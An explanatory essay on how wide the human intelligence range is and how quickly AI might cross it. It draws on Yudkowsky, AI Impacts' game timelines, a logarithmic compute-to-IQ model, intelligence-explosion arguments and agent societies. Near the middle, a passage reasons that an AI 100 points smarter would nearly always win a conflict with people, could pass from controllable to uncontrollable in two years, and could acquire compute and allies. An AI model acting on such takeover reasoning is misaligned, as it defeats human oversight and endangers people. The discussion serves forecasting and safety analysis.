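The wider the human range is on the intelligence scale, the longer a steadily improving AI will take to cross it. A wider range would therefore give people more time between the first AI that can do ordinary jobs and the first that outthinks everyone.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a line of intelligence that runs from the mouse through the chimp to the village idiot, places Einstein just after the village idiot, and continues far beyond him. He puts the two humans close together because their brains share the same design, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimp's design differs from both by much more. People usually picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale because they deal only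 with other people.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander describes a forecast in which, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the next day.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A comment by Anna Salamon on the original post, at the blog Overcoming Bias, helps explain the disagreement. She pointed out that the chart could measure either the effort needed to design a mind or what that mind can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to get from chimp-like ancestors to humans than to produce the differences among humans, so the chart looks right as a measure of effort, but it is much less obviously right as a measure of accomplishment.

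Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but replied that anyone can make Einstein's lead look enormous by choosing a suitable scale, such as the number of times a person has invented general relativity. He wanted to compare the minds themselves. A clone of Einstein locked in an asylum would accomplish much less than the original but be just as intelligent.

Another reader noticed that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, the brain parts Yudkowsky had listed. Judging intelligence by shared parts would therefore place mice close to Einstein too.

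### Decades in games, years in mathematics

Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at how long machines had actually taken to cross the human range. These are the group's estimates:

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any person | 49 |
| Go | beginner | better than any person | more than 30 |
| Draughts | beginner | better than any person | more than 30 |
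| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | beginner | strong professional | about 21 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

The chess figure, which is the most detailed, comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The next most detailed figures, for Go and StarCraft, come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The other two are in summaries that AI Impacts (2020) published the same month.

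Chess programs gained 43 rating points a year between 1957, when they were rated about 800, and 2006, when they reached 2902 and overtook the highest-rated person. They then gained 47 points a year, reaching 3558 by 2020. The early ratings are poorly documented, but the programs seem to have kept improving at about the same rate as they passed the best human players.

The chess data are good evidence against a sudden leap in chess, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. A commenter on Grace's work suggested that the best players might just be much better trained than the rest, though we can't tell from the data how much of the difference comes from training. If most of it does, chess skill could vary widely even if general ability varied little. We also can't use chess to measure the gap between mouse and human, because mice can't play and the first complete program already played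 about as well as a human beginner.

AI crossed the human range in mathematics much faster. In late 2021, OpenAI's best language models still failed over 40% of a set of primary-school word problems. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and systems from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.

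The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors.

In about five years, AI therefore went from primary-school problems to one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof thus shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but AI can also solve research problems with little guidance, as OpenAI's results show.

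Mathematics took five years, about a tenth of the time chess took, but much of the difference comes from faster growth in resources. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, chess programs gained about ten orders of magnitude of computing power in 49 years. Effective compute for language models has grown about tenfold a year, so mathematics took about five orders of magnitude. By this rough measure, the human range in mathematics was half as wide as in chess, and relatively narrower still if we count improvements in chess algorithms. Yudkowsky was right that AI could pass people within a few years, although the five orders of magnitude it took are not a tiny distance.

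### Why do such similar brains perform so differently?

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that similar brains can differ greatly in ability even if intelligence is very hard to improve. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could fix one in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. An inventor whose first car barely moves still has that work to do, and might be two centuries away from a rocket car.

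Human brains may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. This "mutational load" would make some people more capable than others, however hard the basic design was to improve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that differences among people are very little evidence of how fast AI will progress. The argument undermines Yudkowsky's inference from similar brains, but it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong.

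A reader asked Grace whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better examples of one design. She replied that it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design but only broken examples of it. Language models have fit the reader's suggestion better than she expected. Developers have often improved them by training similar designs with much more computation, so a weak model can be an undersized example of a design that works well. But each improvement needs a larger budget, so it takes more than a quick repair.

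An answer in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that the best human minds may be near a peak that most people fall short of because of mutations. If so, AI would need a lot of resources to go much beyond that peak, except at specialised tasks. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is some evidence against this, since Claude is a general-purpose model and mathematics is one of the hardest things people do.

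One of the other explanations Alexander considers is that brains may be so specialised for activities such as moving through trees that playing chess is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a video game. A weak player would then use only a tiny part of the brain's power, and a strong one much more. But people also vary widely at driving, which relies on the vision and movement that brains evolved for.

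AI may instead be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average ability stays in the human range for years. Recent models fit this pattern well, since those that can do research mathematics still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Finally, Alexander suggests that the human range really is immense. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gains 4 points a year, it will go from chimp to village idiot in 7.5 years, but will need another 37.5 to reach Einstein. If its score doubles every five years instead, the first stage will take about 6.5 years and the second 10. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether progress on the scale is linear or exponential.

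Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program. Doubling human brain size would be an increase of about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so the doubling would go with a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which Grace very roughly equates to 300 chess points. But the correlation may partly reflect other causes, such as childhood nutrition, and nobody has observed a person with a brain twice the normal size.

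### Eighteen tenfold steps

Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, a range of 90 points. If each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 50 points, as the LessWrong writer says, AI needs about two such increases to cross that range. That would take about two years if compute grows tenfold a year. At the 15 to 20 points a year that TrackingAI measured, it would take four and a half to six years.

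Raising the score from 100 to 1,000 takes 18 tenfold increases in compute, each adding 50 points. (No IQ test could measure a score of 1,000, so the number is only shorthand for 18 steps above an average person.) As compute grows from 1 unit to 10, 100 and 1,000, the score rises from 100 to 150, 200 and 250. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces only steady growth in the score. At a tenfold increase each year, AI would need 18 years to go from 100 to 1,000. If compute doubled every two years instead, the score would rise by about 7 points a year.

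The writer doubts that 18 steps are possible in practice. Processors can become about five orders of magnitude more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information. Better algorithms might provide another five. Data centres already use around 1% of the world's electricity, so they could expand by about two more orders of magnitude before they needed a much larger economy. At 50 points per step, those 12 steps would take AI from 100 to 700. At 25 points per step they would take it to 400, and at 100 points, to 1,300.

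Training data is another limit. By the usual rule for dividing a training budget, 18 orders of magnitude more compute would need nine orders of magnitude more data, and some of it would have to be much better than anything people have written. The writer therefore expects IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development. Scores would probably be highest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and so help produce good training data.

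Even on this relatively modest forecast, the writer thinks a gap of 100 points would decide a conflict. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between two scores matters, not their ratio, so 350 against 250 is as uneven as 200 against 100. On the writer's average S-curve, every 50 points multiplies the odds of succeeding at a task by 81. If two opponents are 100 points apart and a task's difficulty is halfway between them, the stronger succeeds 98.8% of the time and the weaker 1.2%. An AI that could make the conflict depend on such tasks would nearly always win.

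At 50 points a year, AI gains 100 points in two years. In that time, it might go from a system people could control to one they couldn't, without any sudden explosion of intelligence.

But the result of a conflict also depends on what each side starts with. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, gives the example of a chess engine that starts without its queen and so can't beat the human champion. A very intelligent AI with little computing power and no allies might be at a similar disadvantage at first, although it could use its intelligence to acquire both.

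### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says Good's argument depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

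He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic and *k* is below 1. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets log₁₀(1,000) = 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up economic growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI improves itself faster than people can react.

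The LessWrong writer's logarithmic scale is compatible with all three, not only with a fizzle. It gives how much compute each step requires, not how long a smarter AI would need to find that compute or better algorithms. Suppose the first 50-point step takes a year. AI then gains 300 points in just under two years if each later step takes half as long as the one before, in six years if every step takes a year, and in 63 years if each step takes twice as long as the last.

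Yudkowsky expects an explosion, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. Our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so evolution did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size to get from our ape-like ancestors to us. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million, so progress did not slow down tenfold either.

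Brains also grew as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking had been of little use, the greater efficiency would have led to smaller brains that used less energy.

This is good evidence that higher intelligence doesn't always need exponentially more hardware. But effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, and nobody knows how large those were in human brains, so the fossil record doesn't refute the logarithmic scale. Much of our advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language and shared knowledge, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold.

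He also expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve very rapidly, with little in between. AI has improved steadily for years, and much of the progress came from more computing power, which he expected to matter less than algorithms. But people paid for the computers and directed most of the research, so this progress doesn't show what an AI could do without their help. Second Thoughts expects training runs to limit self-improvement, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for an expensive experiment to finish. It therefore predicts a messy period of years, perhaps decades, in which AI is only moderately smarter than people.

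### Could a society of agents get around the limit?

If a single mind becomes too expensive to improve, developers could run more copies of the minds they have. The logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of the compute this would require. The estimate assumes a task at which a stronger model succeeds half the time, a weaker model that can make many independent attempts, and a perfect checker that picks out any success. The last column uses the writer's separate rate for running a model, 100 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

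| Gap in IQ points | Weaker model's chance per attempt | Attempts needed to match the stronger model | Cost of running the stronger model once, in attempts by the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 57 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 in 6,600 | 4,500 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 in 43 million | 30 million | 100 |

Once a stronger model exists, running it is far cheaper than running enough copies of the weaker one to match it. Copies make more sense if developers can't afford to train the stronger model, since a 200-point improvement would take 10,000 times the training compute. But as the gap between the models grows, repeated attempts by the weaker one soon become hopeless. To do better, the copies would have to divide up the work or build on one another's results.

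Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect this in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the ideas of a single scale of intelligence and of one gigantic mind that improves itself. In their view, every earlier intelligence explosion came from a new way of combining minds. Language let people pass on knowledge so that others didn't have to rediscover it. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the whole economy.

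Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give them different parts of the work and combine their results, and each copy could do the same. For this to work on a large scale, they think agents will need institutions like courts and markets, with fixed roles that any suitable agent can fill.

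They also see a society inside individual AI models. In an earlier study, they found that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, carry on something like a debate between different points of view. This behaviour increased although developers rewarded such models only for correct answers, and strengthening it made the models more accurate. This is evidence that argument helps reasoning, but not that the argument requires many agents. If one model can hold the whole debate, developers may do better to enlarge that model than to add more agents. Single agents have often matched teams given the same amount of computing.

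The historical argument has a similar weakness. People had to work together because nobody could enlarge a human brain, whereas developers can enlarge an AI model. On the other hand, AI agents may cooperate much better than people do. Yudkowsky thinks adding scientists helps science surprisingly little, and he mostly blames human limitations such as slow speech, long schooling and bureaucracy. An AI, by contrast, could give its copies everything it had learned.

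The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, criticises the argument in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He writes that groups of people can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, and that science seems to get less and less from each extra unit of investment. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out. If so, accumulated human knowledge made today's AI possible, but neither people nor societies of agents would get much further. Holme doesn't claim to know that this is true. He also warns against arguing from human society at all, since AI agents may soon develop in ways with no human counterpart.

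The Riemann proof is evidence against a general standstill, because an expert and an AI got further on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It is weaker evidence for a society of agents, because the proof assistant Lean could check every step. A society arguing about economic policy has no such checker and could easily agree on a mistake.

### What would prove each side wrong?

Yudkowsky wanted people on every side to write down how much ability they expect from each investment, so that evidence could contradict them. If resources grew at a constant rate and general-purpose AI took as long to go from ordinary to outstanding human ability as it had taken to go from chimp to ordinary human ability, the claim that the human range is narrow would be hard to defend. The claim that the range is wide would be hard to defend if AI went from mediocre to better than anyone within months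 in field after field, without faster growth in resources.

The logarithmic model predicts that each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep adding about the same number of points. Researchers could test this by giving unpublished questions to AI models of known compute. If later tenfold increases added far more or far fewer points than earlier ones, the logarithmic model would be wrong.

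To test whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement, developers would have to let it do nearly all the research with a fixed supply of chips. There would be no intelligence explosion if each equal improvement then took longer than the last, but if each came sooner, the prediction that progress will fizzle out would be wrong. The current speed of progress can't show which would happen, because people keep adding money and chips.

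Evans and colleagues would be wrong if, given equal total budgets for training and running, one large model kept matching the best-organised society of agents on long research projects as those budgets grew. The standstill Holme describes would be refuted if societies of agents kept producing important new results that outsiders could check, and larger societies produced correspondingly more of them.
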